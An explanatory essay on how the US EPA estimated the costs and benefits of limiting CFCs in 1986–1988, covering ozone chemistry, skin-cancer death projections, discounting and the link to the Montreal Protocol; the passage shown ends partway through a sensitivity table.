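# The EPA's cost-benefit analysis of CFC controls, 1986–1988

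## Ozone, CFCs and the analysis the EPA had to produce

Between 1986 and 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the value to Americans of limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The EPA projected how many people would fall ill and die if CFC use kept growing (about 3.7 million extra American deaths among people born before 2075, in the final version), put a money value on preventing those deaths, and compared it with the cost of controls. The estimated benefits far exceeded the costs, even if only the United States cut its use. American diplomats were negotiating a treaty on CFCs, the Montreal Protocol, at the time, and White House economists took up the EPA's figures four months before it was signed. The episode is also relevant to a question now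 asked about artificial intelligence, which is when a country benefits from holding back a technology whose harms cross borders.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Industry liked CFCs because they are stable. They cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, made the bubbles in plastic foam, cleaned electronic parts and sterilised medical instruments. *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), cited an industry estimate that 5,000 American businesses used CFCs to produce $28 billion worth of goods and services a year. Halons, related chemicals that contain bromine, put out fires in ships, planes and computer rooms.

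The stability of CFCs also causes the problem, because it lets them build up in the lower atmosphere and eventually reach the stratosphere, a layer roughly 10 to 30 miles above the ground. A more reactive gas would break down before it got that far. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light splits CFCs and frees chlorine atoms. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this in 1974, eleven years before anyone reported a loss of ozone.

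Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃), where ordinary oxygen has two (O₂). Sunlight in the stratosphere breaks some O₂ into single atoms, and a single atom can join an O₂ molecule to make ozone. Other natural reactions destroy ozone at about the same rate, so the total stays roughly steady. It is a small total: at ground-level pressure the whole layer would be about 3 millimetres thick. Chlorine speeds up the destruction, in a cycle of two steps that the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) sets out:

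- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

First, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone. A free oxygen atom then combines with that oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine. Together, the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine atom can start again. This is why a gas present only in trace amounts can matter so much. Bromine from halons goes through the same cycle.

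How much ultraviolet light reaches the ground depends on its wavelength. Ultraviolet-C, the shortest band (below 290 nanometres, or billionths of a metre), never reaches the ground. Ultraviolet-A, the longest (320 to 400 nanometres), passes through ozone freely. Ultraviolet-B, the band in between, gets partly through, so its strength at the surface varies with the amount of ozone overhead. Ozone best absorbs the shorter wavelengths, which also do the most harm. Light at 300 nanometres damages DNA about 300 times as effectively as light at 320. When the ozone layer thins, the extra light is therefore disproportionately from the more harmful wavelengths. Measured by its biological effect, ultraviolet-B exposure rises by more than 1 percent for a 1 percent loss of ozone.

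The harm also arrives late, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The EPA estimated the lifetimes of the main CFCs at 64 years for CFC-11, 88 for CFC-113 and 108 for CFC-12, and GAO repeated these figures. A lifetime here is the time it takes for a quantity of gas to shrink to about 37 percent of its original amount. At that rate, more than 60 percent of the CFC-12 that escaped in 1988 would still be in the air in 2038.

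Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long, holding emissions steady does not hold the concentration steady. CFC-12, for example, has a lifetime of 108 years, so natural processes remove about 0.9 percent of the atmospheric stock each year. In the mid-1980s the concentration was rising by about 5 percent a year, so new emissions must have been adding nearly 6 percent. To stop the rise, emissions would have to fall to 0.9 percent of the stock, a cut of about 84 percent. The EPA put the required cut at about 85 percent for both CFC-11 and CFC-12. Even halving emissions would not stop the growth at once. A freeze would leave the stock growing for more than a century, and much of the damage at stake in 1987 would fall on people not yet born.

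Forecasts of the ozone loss were less certain. Between 1975 and 1985, successive versions of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's computer model of the atmosphere predicted an average loss of 12.4 percent if emissions of the two main CFCs stayed at their 1974 level. The standard deviation across versions was 3.8 percentage points. Rising carbon dioxide and methane would offset some of the loss, so any forecast also depended on guesses about those gases. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring, which no atmospheric model had predicted. Later measurements showed losses of as much as half.

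The EPA left the Antarctic ozone losses out of its calculation because nobody had yet explained them well enough. It also left out an international panel's finding, reported in March 1988, that ozone had thinned over the northern middle latitudes. If anything, both omissions made its projections too low.

### The two legal duties

Congress strengthened the EPA's authority over ozone in its 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Section 157(b) required the EPA Administrator to propose controls on any substance or activity that he judged likely to affect the stratosphere, if the effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The EPA took this to mean that it had to show only a reasonable probability of harm, not that any harm had occurred.

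White House staff read the law in much the same way. On 18 May 1987, a working group of officials wrote to the cabinet that the Act set a low threshold for action compared with other environmental laws. They worried that it would require the United States to regulate alone, which would hurt American firms. Their paper is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987).

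The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, under other statutes. Aerosols' share of American production of the two main CFCs fell from 56 percent in 1974 to about 5 percent by the mid-1980s. But other uses kept growing. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, left the EPA with court deadlines of 1 December 1987 for a proposal and 1 August 1988 for a final decision.

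The other duty came from the President. Executive Order 12291, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, required agencies to prepare a regulatory impact analysis (RIA), a study of costs and benefits, for every "major" rule. A rule counted as major if it was likely to do any one of the following:

- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year;
- cause a major increase in costs or prices for consumers, industries, governments or regions;
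- do significant harm to competition, employment, investment, productivity, innovation or the ability of American firms to compete with foreign ones.

The EPA thought that CFC controls probably met the first test, so it prepared an RIA. On 14 December 1987, it published its proposed limits on CFCs in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, alongside a short rule that required producers, importers and exporters to report their 1986 quantities. It judged that the reporting rule was not major and did not prepare an RIA for it.

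Under section 157(b), the EPA's duty to regulate CFCs depended on the danger they posed, while the executive order required the agency to count and compare costs and benefits. Section 157(b) also required the EPA to consider feasibility and cost, but its operative passage did not require benefits to exceed costs. On a plain reading, a poor result in the RIA would not have excused the agency from proposing some kind of rule.

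### The documents and their dates

The calculation went through several versions, and it matters which existed before the treaty. The dates below come from the EPA, except the date of the White House memo, which comes from the Reagan Library's folder.

| Date | Document | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| January 1986 | Stratospheric Ozone Protection Plan (EPA) | To lay out a programme of research and a framework for deciding on domestic and international controls |
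| December 1986 | Draft risk assessment (EPA) | To project ozone loss and its effects on health and the environment, for review by the EPA's Science Advisory Board |
| 15 May 1987 | Memo from the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the White House economists | To get a paragraph on benefits and costs into a background paper for the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet-level body reviewing the American position |
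| 16 September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | To commit its parties to cut CFC use in steps to half the 1986 level from 1998 and to freeze halon use |
| December 1987 | Draft RIA (EPA) | To accompany the proposed rule that would carry out the Protocol in the United States |
| 1 August 1988 | Final RIA (EPA) | To accompany the final rule, with revisions after public comment |

The EPA did not publish the final risk assessment until late 1987 (its own RIA gives October in one place and December in another), so the CEA's economists, who cited it in May, had to rely on a version that was still under revision. The draft RIA came out three months after the United States signed the treaty, and the final one nearly eleven months after. Of the documents in the table, only the CEA's short memo compared benefits and costs in dollars before the signing. A figure that the EPA first produced in August 1988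 could not have persuaded a negotiator in 1987, even if it is correct and important.

### The terms of a cost-benefit analysis

A cost-benefit analysis expresses a policy's benefits and costs in money and compares them. Analysts measure both against a baseline, which is the future they expect without the policy.

Costs and benefits rarely fall in the same year, and people generally prefer a sum now to the same sum later, so economists reduce future amounts before adding them up. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which they do so, and the *present value* is the reduced amount. At a discount rate r, an amount F due in t years has a present value of F ÷ (1 + r)^t. A roof repair that will cost $1,000 in ten years has a present value of about $614 at a discount rate of 5 percent. Over long periods, the choice of rate can affect the result more than anything else. The present value of $1,000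 a hundred years away is $138 at 2 percent and about $3 at 6 percent. Controls on CFCs cost money from the start, while their benefits build up over generations, so the choice of rate matters far more than it would for a rule whose benefits come sooner, such as one on ladder safety.

The *value of a statistical life* is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not on the worth of a particular person. Suppose a safer road junction would lower the yearly risk of death for each of 100,000 residents by 1 in 100,000, and each would pay $50 a year for it. The town could then expect one fewer death a year, though nobody would know in advance whose life would be saved. Together the residents would pay $5 million a year to prevent that death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million.

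The EPA counted as costs the extra resources that the economy would need to supply the same goods and services without CFCs. It left out transfers, such as the extra money that buyers pay to sellers when a rule makes a product scarce and raises its price, because these are not a cost to society as a whole.

The *benefit-cost ratio* is total benefits divided by total costs. A flood wall that costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of damage has a ratio of 5 to 1. A high ratio is reassuring when the estimates are uncertain, because they would have to be badly wrong for costs to exceed benefits. But the ratio is a poor guide to how much to do, because it combines the most and least useful parts of a policy.

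To choose between options, analysts look at the *incremental net benefit*, the extra benefit minus the extra cost of moving from one option to the next stricter one. If a second metre of flood wall costs another $3 million and prevents another $4 million of damage, its incremental net benefit is $1 million, and the town should build it even though the wall's overall ratio of benefits to costs drops to 2.8 to 1. A third metre that cost $3 million and prevented only $1 million of damage would waste $2 million, even though the benefits of the whole wall would still be nearly twice its costs.

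## How the EPA estimated skin-cancer deaths

Avoided skin cancers made up nearly all of the benefits that the EPA valued in dollars, so the result depended on how many people it expected to die without controls. To get that number, the EPA estimated CFC use, emissions, ozone loss, ultraviolet exposure, cancer cases and deaths, each from the one before. An error in an early estimate therefore carries through to the deaths, and two of the steps enlarge it. In the EPA's model, ozone loss speeds up as chlorine accumulates, and the deadlier of the two common skin cancers increases faster than exposure does.

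### CFC use without controls

The EPA began with a no-controls baseline, a future in which no government limits CFCs or halons. It divided the world into six regions, estimated how much of each chemical each region used in 1986, and applied yearly growth rates. The EPA assumed that American use of most CFCs would grow by 3.75 percent a year until 1992 and by 2.5 percent after that. Use in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe would grow by 8 percent a year until 1990, in line with plans the Soviet government had announced during the treaty talks. Use in China and India would grow by 15 percent a year until 1992 and by 10 percent until 2000. From 2000 to 2050, CFC use would grow by 2.5 percent a year everywhere and then stop growing.

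The EPA projected that world use of these chemicals, weighted by their power to destroy ozone, would rise from about 1 billion kilograms in 1986 to more than 7 billion in 2050. Much of this increase comes from compounding, since growth of 2.5 percent a year multiplies a quantity by 3.4 in fifty years. The EPA assumed that use would level off in 2050 to simplify the modelling, and called this assumption arbitrary.

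The EPA based its growth rates on the link between CFC use and income. CFC use had generally grown faster than income per person, so a growing world economy would probably use more CFCs. In the draft RIA of December 1987, the EPA had assumed that American use would grow by 2.5 percent a year from 1986. But American production of CFC-11 rose by 11 percent in 1987 and production of CFC-12 by 14.3 percent, so the EPA raised its growth rates for the years to 1992.

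The evidence for later decades was much weaker. Even for 1985, a team at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, could not trace 31 percent of American CFC-12 use to any particular product, and data from developing countries were worse. The EPA had to use these data to project CFC use for another 64 years, and it acknowledged that forecasts over such a period were "necessarily speculative".

The EPA also assumed in its baseline that governments would never respond, even as the damage grew. In its projection, the world has lost almost a sixth of its ozone by 2050 and is still using CFCs at the highest rate in history. Governments would probably have stepped in before then. The baseline therefore measures the harm from never controlling CFCs, which is much greater than the harm from controlling them ten years late. An official deciding in 1987 whether to act or wait needed to know how much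 harm a delay would cause, which the EPA's totals do not measure.

### From emissions to ozone loss

Products release CFCs at different rates. Spray cans release them at once. Car air conditioners leak about a tenth of their remaining gas each year, and the EPA assumed that all of it had escaped after four years. Home refrigerators leak about 1.5 percent a year and release the rest after 17 years. Rigid polyurethane foam holds its gas even longer, releasing less than a third in the first six years. Emissions therefore lag behind use, so a product can do much of its damage long after it is sold.

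To turn emissions into ozone loss, the EPA used a set of equations that P. S. Connell of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had fitted to the results of the laboratory's atmospheric model. The model was one-dimensional, which means that it treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no difference between the tropics and the poles. It produced these global losses, in percent:

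| Option | 2025 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4.6 | 15.7 | 50 (cap) | 50 (cap) |
| CFC use frozen at its 1986 level | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| CFC use cut by 20 percent | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| CFC use cut by 50 percent, no limit on halons | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Protocol case (CFC use cut by 50 percent, halons frozen) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Without controls, the projected ozone loss rises from 15.7 percent in 2050 to 50 percent by 2075, even though CFC use has stopped growing, because chlorine and bromine keep accumulating. The EPA capped the loss at 50 percent because the data behind Connell's equations did not support them beyond that point, and it noted that the cap made its estimates of harm too low. The limit of the data also casts doubt on the estimates for the years just before the cap, because more than two-thirds of the projected loss appears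 between 2050 and 2075, as the equations approach that limit.

The EPA's figures for the Protocol case are low even though it assumed participation of 94 percent among other developed countries and 65 percent among developing countries. It also assumed that CFC use would grow more slowly in countries that stayed out, because industry would be spending its research money on substitutes. Freezing halons reduces the projected ozone loss by 2100 from 4.0 percent to 1.2 percent.

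In April 1987 a United Nations meeting in Würzburg compared the main atmospheric models. It found that the EPA's simplified model gave results within the range of the more complex ones, though slightly low in some cases. Models that included latitude predicted a larger average ozone loss, with the greatest losses above 40 degrees, roughly the latitude of Philadelphia. The comparison could not reveal errors that all the models shared, such as their failure to predict the Antarctic losses.

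The projections also assumed that carbon dioxide and methane, which offset some ozone loss, would keep rising through the next century. When the EPA instead assumed that governments would slow the growth of these gases to hold global warming to 2°C, the projected ozone loss in the Protocol case was much higher.

### From ozone loss to cancer cases

Basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma are the two common skin cancers, and doctors group them together as nonmelanoma skin cancer. Americans developed more than 500,000 cases a year in the 1980s. The EPA projected the increase with this formula:

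fractional change in cases = (1 + fractional change in exposure)^b − 1

The exponent b is the dose-response coefficient. If b is 2, a 1 percent rise in exposure causes about 2 percent more cases. The EPA's central values of b for squamous cancer were 2.03 for white men and 2.22 for white women. For basal cancer, they were 1.29 for white men and 0.74 for white women. The EPA assumed that ozone loss would not cause these cancers in people who were not white.

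An example with assumed exposures shows how the formula behaves. Take squamous cancer in white men, and suppose that exposure rises by 157 percent without controls and by 4 percent in the Protocol case:

- No controls: 2.57^2.03 − 1 ≈ 5.8, or about 580 percent more cases.
- Protocol case: 1.04^2.03 − 1 ≈ 0.083, or about 8 percent more cases.

Exposure rises about 39 times as much in the first line as in the second, and cases rise about 70 times as much. Because b is greater than 1, each further rise of the same size in exposure adds more cases than the one before.

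The measure of exposure has to match the coefficient. Scientists weight each wavelength of ultraviolet light by how much it contributes to a particular harm, such as DNA damage or sunburn. The coefficient of 2.03 applies when exposure is measured by DNA damage; for the same cancer, the EPA's coefficient is 2.21 if the measure is sunburn. Using the sunburn coefficient with a 157 percent rise in DNA-damaging light would give an increase of about 705 percent, an overstatement of more than a fifth.

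The coefficients were uncertain. For squamous cancer in white men, the range within one standard error of the central value is 1.42 to 2.64. Over that range, a 4 percent rise in exposure increases cases by between 6 and 11 percent, while a 157 percent rise increases them by between about 280 and 1,110 percent. The formula is therefore least precise in the scenario without controls, which accounts for almost all the deaths.

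To convert rates into numbers of people, the EPA divided the population by sex, race, age (nine groups) and latitude (three bands). It considered three generations: people already alive, those born from 1986 to 2029, and those born from 2030 to 2074. It projected that without controls, these generations would have about 178 million extra nonmelanoma cancers. By comparison, at the 1980s rate and with no population growth, Americans would have about 90 million cases in 180 years.

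### From cases to deaths

Few people die of these cancers. The EPA assumed, on limited evidence, that 0.31 percent of basal cases and about 3.75 percent of squamous cases are fatal. Multiplying its projected cases by those fractions gives the deaths in the last column below.

| Option | Extra basal cases (millions) | Extra squamous cases (millions) | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 91.5 | 86.5 | 3,530,000 |
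| CFC use frozen | 10.7 | 6.7 | 283,000 |
| CFC use cut by 20 percent | 8.5 | 5.2 | 222,000 |
| CFC use cut by 50 percent, no limit on halons | 6.0 | 3.6 | 154,000 |
| Protocol case | 3.2 | 1.9 | 81,000 |

In the no-controls row, basal cancer accounts for about 0.28 million deaths (91.5 million × 0.0031) and squamous cancer for about 3.24 million (86.5 million × 0.0375). Together they make up about 3.5 million of the 3.7 million deaths the EPA reported. Melanoma, a rarer and far more dangerous skin cancer, accounts for the rest. The EPA projected more than 890,000 extra melanoma cases. In the 1980s there were about 25,000 new melanoma cases and 5,000 melanoma deaths a year. At that ratio, the extra cases would lead to about 180,000 deaths, roughly the number remaining.

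Squamous cancer causes 92 percent of the nonmelanoma deaths, and the total depends heavily on a single fatality figure. If the true figure were half as large, the projection would fall by about 1.6 million deaths.

The projected deaths also depend on the mix of cancers. The EPA estimated that about 1 percent of all nonmelanoma cases were fatal, which matches its separate fatality fractions for the two cancers if a fifth of the cases are squamous. In the no-controls projection, squamous cancer makes up almost half of the extra cases because its coefficient is higher, and this raises the average fatality of those cases to 2 percent. The projected deaths are therefore twice what the overall rate of the 1980s would suggest, even though neither cancer becomes more deadly. This result follows from the formula, but it depends on the formula holding at exposures far above those of the 1980s.

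Most of the deaths are also among people who were not yet born. The count covers everyone born before 2075, so it includes people who would die in the middle of the twenty-second century after living their whole lives with half the ozone layer gone. This pattern comes from the no-controls baseline, in which the ozone layer keeps thinning and each generation does worse than the last, and not from ozone damage in general. Rubenstein, in *Declaration of Reva Rubenstein, Ph.D* (2006), written for the EPA in a lawsuit, made a similar estimate for a year's emissions of methyl bromide, another chemical that destroys ozone. She expected 90 percent of the deaths to be among people already alive, partly because the ozone layer was by then on course to recover.

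### Why the published count kept rising

Officials gave the public or the cabinet several different death counts within two years. They did not all measure the same thing.

| Source | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Draft risk assessment, late 1986 | 800,000 | Extra deaths if current trends continued |
| CEA memo, 15 May 1987 | 992,900 | Deaths avoided by a freeze and a 20 percent cut |
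| EPA Administrator Lee Thomas, 1 December 1987 | 3 million | Deaths avoided by the treaty |
| Final RIA, 1 August 1988 | 3.7 million | Extra deaths with no controls |

The draft figure comes from a newsletter item by Peter Montague, who reported that the EPA expected 40 million skin-cancer cases and 800,000 deaths over the next 88 years. The December 1987 figure comes from Thomas's remarks the day he proposed the rule, as reported in the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

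Part of the apparent disagreement arises because two of the figures count deaths that would happen without controls, while two count deaths that controls would prevent. The difference is small because the controls prevent nearly all of the projected deaths. In the final RIA, the Protocol case avoids about 3.4 million of the 3.5 million nonmelanoma deaths.

The sources also differ on the period covered. Both press accounts put the deaths before about 2075. The CEA's memo, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder, and the final RIA instead count deaths among people born by then, many of whom would die decades later. The EPA's final risk assessment also counted people born through 2075. The newspaper and the newsletter therefore probably shortened the definition, and all four figures probably refer to much the same population.

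That leaves a real increase of more than fourfold, from 800,000 deaths in the draft to 3.7 million in the final version. The increase came from the estimated number of skin-cancer cases, which rose from 40 million to 179 million. Deaths were about 2 percent of cases in both versions.

The CEA credited a freeze and a 20 percent cut with saving 992,900 lives, and a further 30 percent cut with saving 78,700 more. The case counts in the final RIA imply that the freeze and 20 percent cut would avoid about 3.3 million nonmelanoma deaths, more than three times as many, and that the further cut would avoid about 68,000, slightly fewer than before. Because the difference between the two control scenarios changed so little, almost all of the increase in estimated deaths avoided came from a worse projection of the future without controls.

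Growth in CFC use is the most likely reason the final estimate was higher than the draft's. Montague reported that, according to the draft, faster growth would raise cancer risks fourfold. Quadrupling the draft's figures gives 160 million cases and 3.2 million deaths, close to the final result. In its final risk assessment, the EPA also named growth in CFC and halon use as the greatest uncertainty. Its scenarios ranged from an 80 percent reduction in CFC use to growth of 5 percent a year, and its estimates ranged from 6.5 million fewer skin cancers to more than 200 million extra.

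The last increase, from 3 million to 3.7 million, coincides with the higher growth rates that the EPA adopted after the draft RIA. These rates affected only the early years, but they raised the level of use in 2000, and that increase persists through every later decade. World use of CFC-12 after 2000 is about 23 percent higher in the final projection than it would have been with steady growth of 2.5 percent from 1986. The ozone model and the dose-response formula then magnify the difference. The larger jump, between May and December 1987, probably has a similar cause, though the totals alone are not enough to separate the effect of faster growth from that of changes to the ozone model.

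The counts are best read as estimates of deaths if CFC use grew without limit, each based on slightly different assumptions. In its final risk assessment, the EPA put the statistical uncertainty of its estimates at about plus or minus 50 percent, not including uncertainty about growth. So even if CFC use had grown exactly as the EPA assumed, the final figure could be anywhere between roughly 1.9 million and 5.6 million deaths.

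### How well the estimate stands up

The EPA assumed that Americans would spend as much time in the sun as they always had. If half the ozone layer disappeared, many of them would surely cover up or stay indoors, and fewer would die. Talking points for the Domestic Policy Council's meeting of 20 May 1987, held in a folder at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, argued in response to this objection that staying out of the sun is also a loss, because people value being able to go outside freely. This is a good defence of controls, but it doesn't justify the death count. A realistic projection for a world with half its ozone would have fewer deaths and would add a large cost for changed habits. The EPA did not estimate that cost.

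The consulting firm ICF built the health model behind the RIA in the mid-1980s, and for decades the model assumed that people's habits would stay constant. Rubenstein, who worked for the EPA on ozone before joining ICF, defended this assumption in 2006, arguing that any estimate of future habits would be speculative. That is a fair reason to leave changes in habits out of a model of small changes, such as the methyl bromide emissions at issue in her case. It is a weaker reason if exposure more than doubles, because constant habits are then one of the less likely outcomes.

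The EPA's main estimate also assumed that medical treatment would stay the same. The EPA calculated deaths by multiplying cases by a fatality rate, so a treatment that halved the rate would halve the deaths. The last deaths in the count occur more than a century after 1988, and treatment will probably improve somewhat by then. According to the talking points of May 1987, nobody could predict whether a breakthrough would be cheap or expensive. After public comments on the draft, the EPA added tests to the final RIA that assumed better medical technology.

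Melanoma was the most disputed part of the science, but it had little effect on the projected number of deaths. According to the EPA's risk assessment, large studies of patients suggested that ultraviolet-B light played an important role in melanoma, although laboratory experiments had failed to turn pigment cells cancerous with it. The EPA estimated that a 1 percent rise in exposure would increase melanoma cases by 0.5 to 1 percent. If ultraviolet-B did not cause melanoma, projected skin-cancer deaths would fall from 3.7 million to about 3.5 million.

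The EPA's omission of the Antarctic ozone hole is more serious. Its model covered only reactions between gases and left out reactions on the surface of particles. One early study suggested that such reactions could make ozone much more sensitive to chlorine. The EPA also left out the Ozone Trends Panel's findings of March 1988, which clearly linked the Antarctic losses to CFCs.

The omission made the no-controls future look too mild in the early decades, but not from 2075, when the projected ozone loss had already reached the 50 percent cap and a more sensitive model could not have raised it. The cap did not limit the Protocol case, so a more sensitive model would have projected more than 1.9 percent ozone loss and more than 81,000 deaths from nonmelanoma skin cancer even with the treaty in force. The omission therefore made halving CFC use look more adequate than it was. Thomas had called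 for a 95 percent cut two years earlier. By December 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported, he believed that a 50 percent cut would keep ozone at its current level. The Natural Resources Defense Council, whose lawsuit had forced the rule, said at the time that the rule did not go far enough.

### Later estimates of the harm avoided

Researchers have since modelled the "world avoided", meaning what would have happened without CFC controls. In *Have the benefits of protecting the ozone layer been calculated?*, Scheer and Moss describe a study by scientists from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), ICF and the EPA. The scientists estimated that the Montreal Protocol and its later amendments will have prevented about 443 million skin cancers and 63 million cataracts in the United States by the end of the twenty-first century.

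Those figures are well above the EPA's 1988 projections of about 179 million extra skin cancers and 20 million extra cataracts without controls. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because the later study has a different cut-off date and covers the treaty's amendments, which went beyond the 1987 cuts. It is also hard to infer deaths from the number of cases when most are cancers that rarely kill. If the later result holds, the EPA was right about the scale of the danger and may have understated it.

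The later study's estimate is weaker support for the EPA's than it might seem, because ICF did much of the modelling for the RIA, built the health model and took part in the later study. No one can check either estimate against experience, since the world did control CFCs. According to Scheer and Moss, the later study projects that ultraviolet radiation would have tripled by 2080 without the treaty. Julia Lee-Taylor, one of its authors, said that beyond that point the health calculations "start to break down", because such conditions have no precedent. The EPA's 1988 count has the same weakness, since most of the deaths it projects fall in the decades when ozone loss is at or near the cap.

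## Benefits set against costs, and how far the result depended on assumptions

To compare avoided deaths with the cost of doing without CFCs, the EPA valued each death at $3 million in 1985 prices. It discounted future benefits and costs at 2 percent a year, and compared the benefits to Americans born before 2075 with the costs to the United States up to 2075. Under these assumptions, the Protocol case had benefits of $3,575 billion and costs of $21 billion.

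Executive Order 12291 required agencies to maximise net benefits (benefits minus costs) as far as the law allowed. It was the first order to set this test, as Clark (1987) noted in *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The EPA often could not apply it. Of the 15 RIAs it prepared between February 1981 and February 1986, only six put a dollar figure on net benefits. Most of the others stopped at measures such as the cost of each cancer case avoided. The largest gain Clark reported was $6.7 billion, from a stricter limit on lead in motor fuel. The ozone figure is more than 500 times as large, though the comparison is loose because the ozone total adds up benefits over nearly two centuries.

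### The value of a death in 2075

Suppose that preventing a death is worth $3 million whenever the death would have happened. A death prevented in 2075 then has the following present value in 1985, 90 years earlier:

- At 2 percent: $3,000,000 ÷ 1.02^90 ≈ $505,000
- At 6 percent: $3,000,000 ÷ 1.06^90 ≈ $16,000

The EPA did not hold the value constant, however. It assumed that the value of preventing a death would rise with national income per head, on the usual reasoning that richer people will pay more for safety. Chapter 8 of the EPA's RIA puts this growth at an average of 1.7 percent a year until 2075. Chapter 10 puts it at about 1.5 percent, with no growth after 2075. At 1.7 percent, $3 million in 1985 becomes $13.7 million in 2075, and the present values are much higher:

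- At 2 percent: $13,700,000 ÷ 1.02^90 ≈ $2.3 million
- At 6 percent: $13,700,000 ÷ 1.06^90 ≈ $72,000

Until 2075, growth in the value of a life therefore cancelled most of the discounting, and the weight on a death fell by only about 0.3 percent for each year of delay. After 2075 the full 2 percent applied, and many of the projected deaths come after that date.

In one of its own tests, the EPA applied no discounting and valued 3.74 million avoided deaths at $44.2 trillion, or nearly $12 million each. At a constant $3 million each, they would have been worth $11.2 trillion, so the assumed growth in the value of a life roughly quadrupled the total. Without that growth, the deaths avoided in the Protocol case would have been worth roughly $900 billion at a 2 percent discount rate, instead of $3,440 billion. The lower figure is still about 40 times the cost, but about three-quarters of the value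 the EPA reported came from this one assumption.

The EPA warned readers not to treat its value of $3 million per life saved as settled. Some specialists, including the economist W. Kip Viscusi, argued for much higher values for risks people have not chosen. The EPA also ran its calculation with a value of $12 million.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (Sunstein, 2005) reports that by the early 2000s the EPA valued a life at about $6.1 million and federal analysts had long used a standard discount rate of 7 percent. Consumer prices had risen by well over half since 1985, so the value of a life was only modestly higher in real terms than in the EPA's earlier analysis. The discount rate had changed much more. At 7 percent, a constant $3 million in 2075 has a present value of about $6,800 in 1985, roughly one-seventieth of its value at 2 percent.

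### Costs that come before their benefits

A kilogram of CFC-12 that stays out of the air in 2070 goes on protecting people for more than a century. A child who gets less ultraviolet light may avoid a cancer at 70. If the EPA had stopped counting everything in 2075, it would have included the cost of late controls and missed most of what they bought. Its models could not run forever either, so it split the calculation into two accounts:

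- costs before 2075, against benefits to everyone born before 2075, including benefits they would receive after that year;
- costs from 2075 to 2165, against benefits by 2165 to people born after 2075.

The year 2165 comes from an assumption that nobody lives past 90.

The EPA first compared the benefits to people born after 2075 with the costs of controls after that year. In the Protocol case, the health benefits were $680 billion and the costs were $7 billion to $13 billion. The EPA needed this check because some of the benefits to people born earlier also depended on controls paid for after 2075. Someone born in 2025, for example, would be 65 in 2090 and protected partly by the controls in force in 2076. Because the benefits to later generations covered the later costs on their own, the EPA could leave those costs out of the account for earlier generations without changing whether the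 policy passed.

The split slightly raises the ratio of benefits to costs. In the Protocol case, benefits are 170 times costs in the earlier account alone, and about 150 times costs when both accounts are combined.

### What each step added

The EPA's summary table used only its low-cost case, in which industries adopt CFC-saving methods quickly and the methods work well. In its high-cost case, industries act later and save less CFC. The table below gives both cases, in billions of 1985 dollars, for options in which other countries take part. The last two columns show the net benefit each step adds, calculated from the EPA's estimates of benefits and costs.

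| Option | Benefits | Costs (low) | Costs (high) | Gain from the step (low costs) | Gain from the step (high costs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC use frozen | 3,314 | 7 | 19 | 3,307 | 3,295 |
| CFC use cut by 20 percent | 3,396 | 12 | 27 | 77 | 74 |
| CFC use cut by 50 percent, no limit on halons | 3,488 | 13 | 37 | 91 | 82 |
| Protocol case | 3,575 | 21 | 40 | 79 | 84 |
| Protocol case, with a US cut of 80 percent | 3,589 | 24 | 65 | 11 | −11 |

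The Protocol case costs $21 billion under the low cost estimate and $40 billion under the high one. Using the high estimate lowers the ratio of benefits to costs from 170 to 89 and reduces net benefits by about half a percent, to $3,535 billion.

A freeze alone provides about 93 percent of the Protocol case's benefits for a third of its cost, using the low cost estimates. By these estimates, the further cuts are still worthwhile. Going from a freeze to the full Protocol case adds $261 billion in benefits for $14 billion to $21 billion in costs, and the benefits of each step exceed its costs in both cost cases. Only the last step in the table is doubtful. If the United States cut its CFC use by 80 percent while other countries stopped at 50 percent, the extra benefit would be $14 billion and the extra cost $3 billion to $25 billion.

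The EPA's published increments understate the value of the halon freeze. Its table compares each option with the one in the row above. For the Protocol case, that is a worldwide CFC cut of 80 percent with no limit on halons, and the difference is $23 billion. But the Protocol case combines a halon freeze with a smaller CFC cut, so it is not a stricter version of the option above it. The natural comparison, with a 50 percent CFC cut and no halon limit, gives $79 billion.

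The $3.3 trillion estimate of the freeze's benefit is less reliable than the $261 billion estimate for going further. The first is measured against a future with no controls, so it depends on the assumption that governments would let half the ozone layer disappear. The second compares futures with different levels of control, in all of which projected ozone loss stays below 7 percent in 2075. It still assumes that governments would otherwise leave a freeze in place without ever tightening it, but it does not depend on a forecast of ozone loss far beyond the range of the models.

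### Which assumptions mattered

The EPA reran the comparison with different assumptions. In these tests, it compared the Protocol case with no controls, counted only avoided deaths as benefits, and used the low-cost case. The main results are below, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Assumption | Value of deaths avoided | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (2 percent, $3 million per life) | 3,440 | 21 | 3,419 |
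| Discount rate of 0 percent | 43,214 | 60 | 43,154 |
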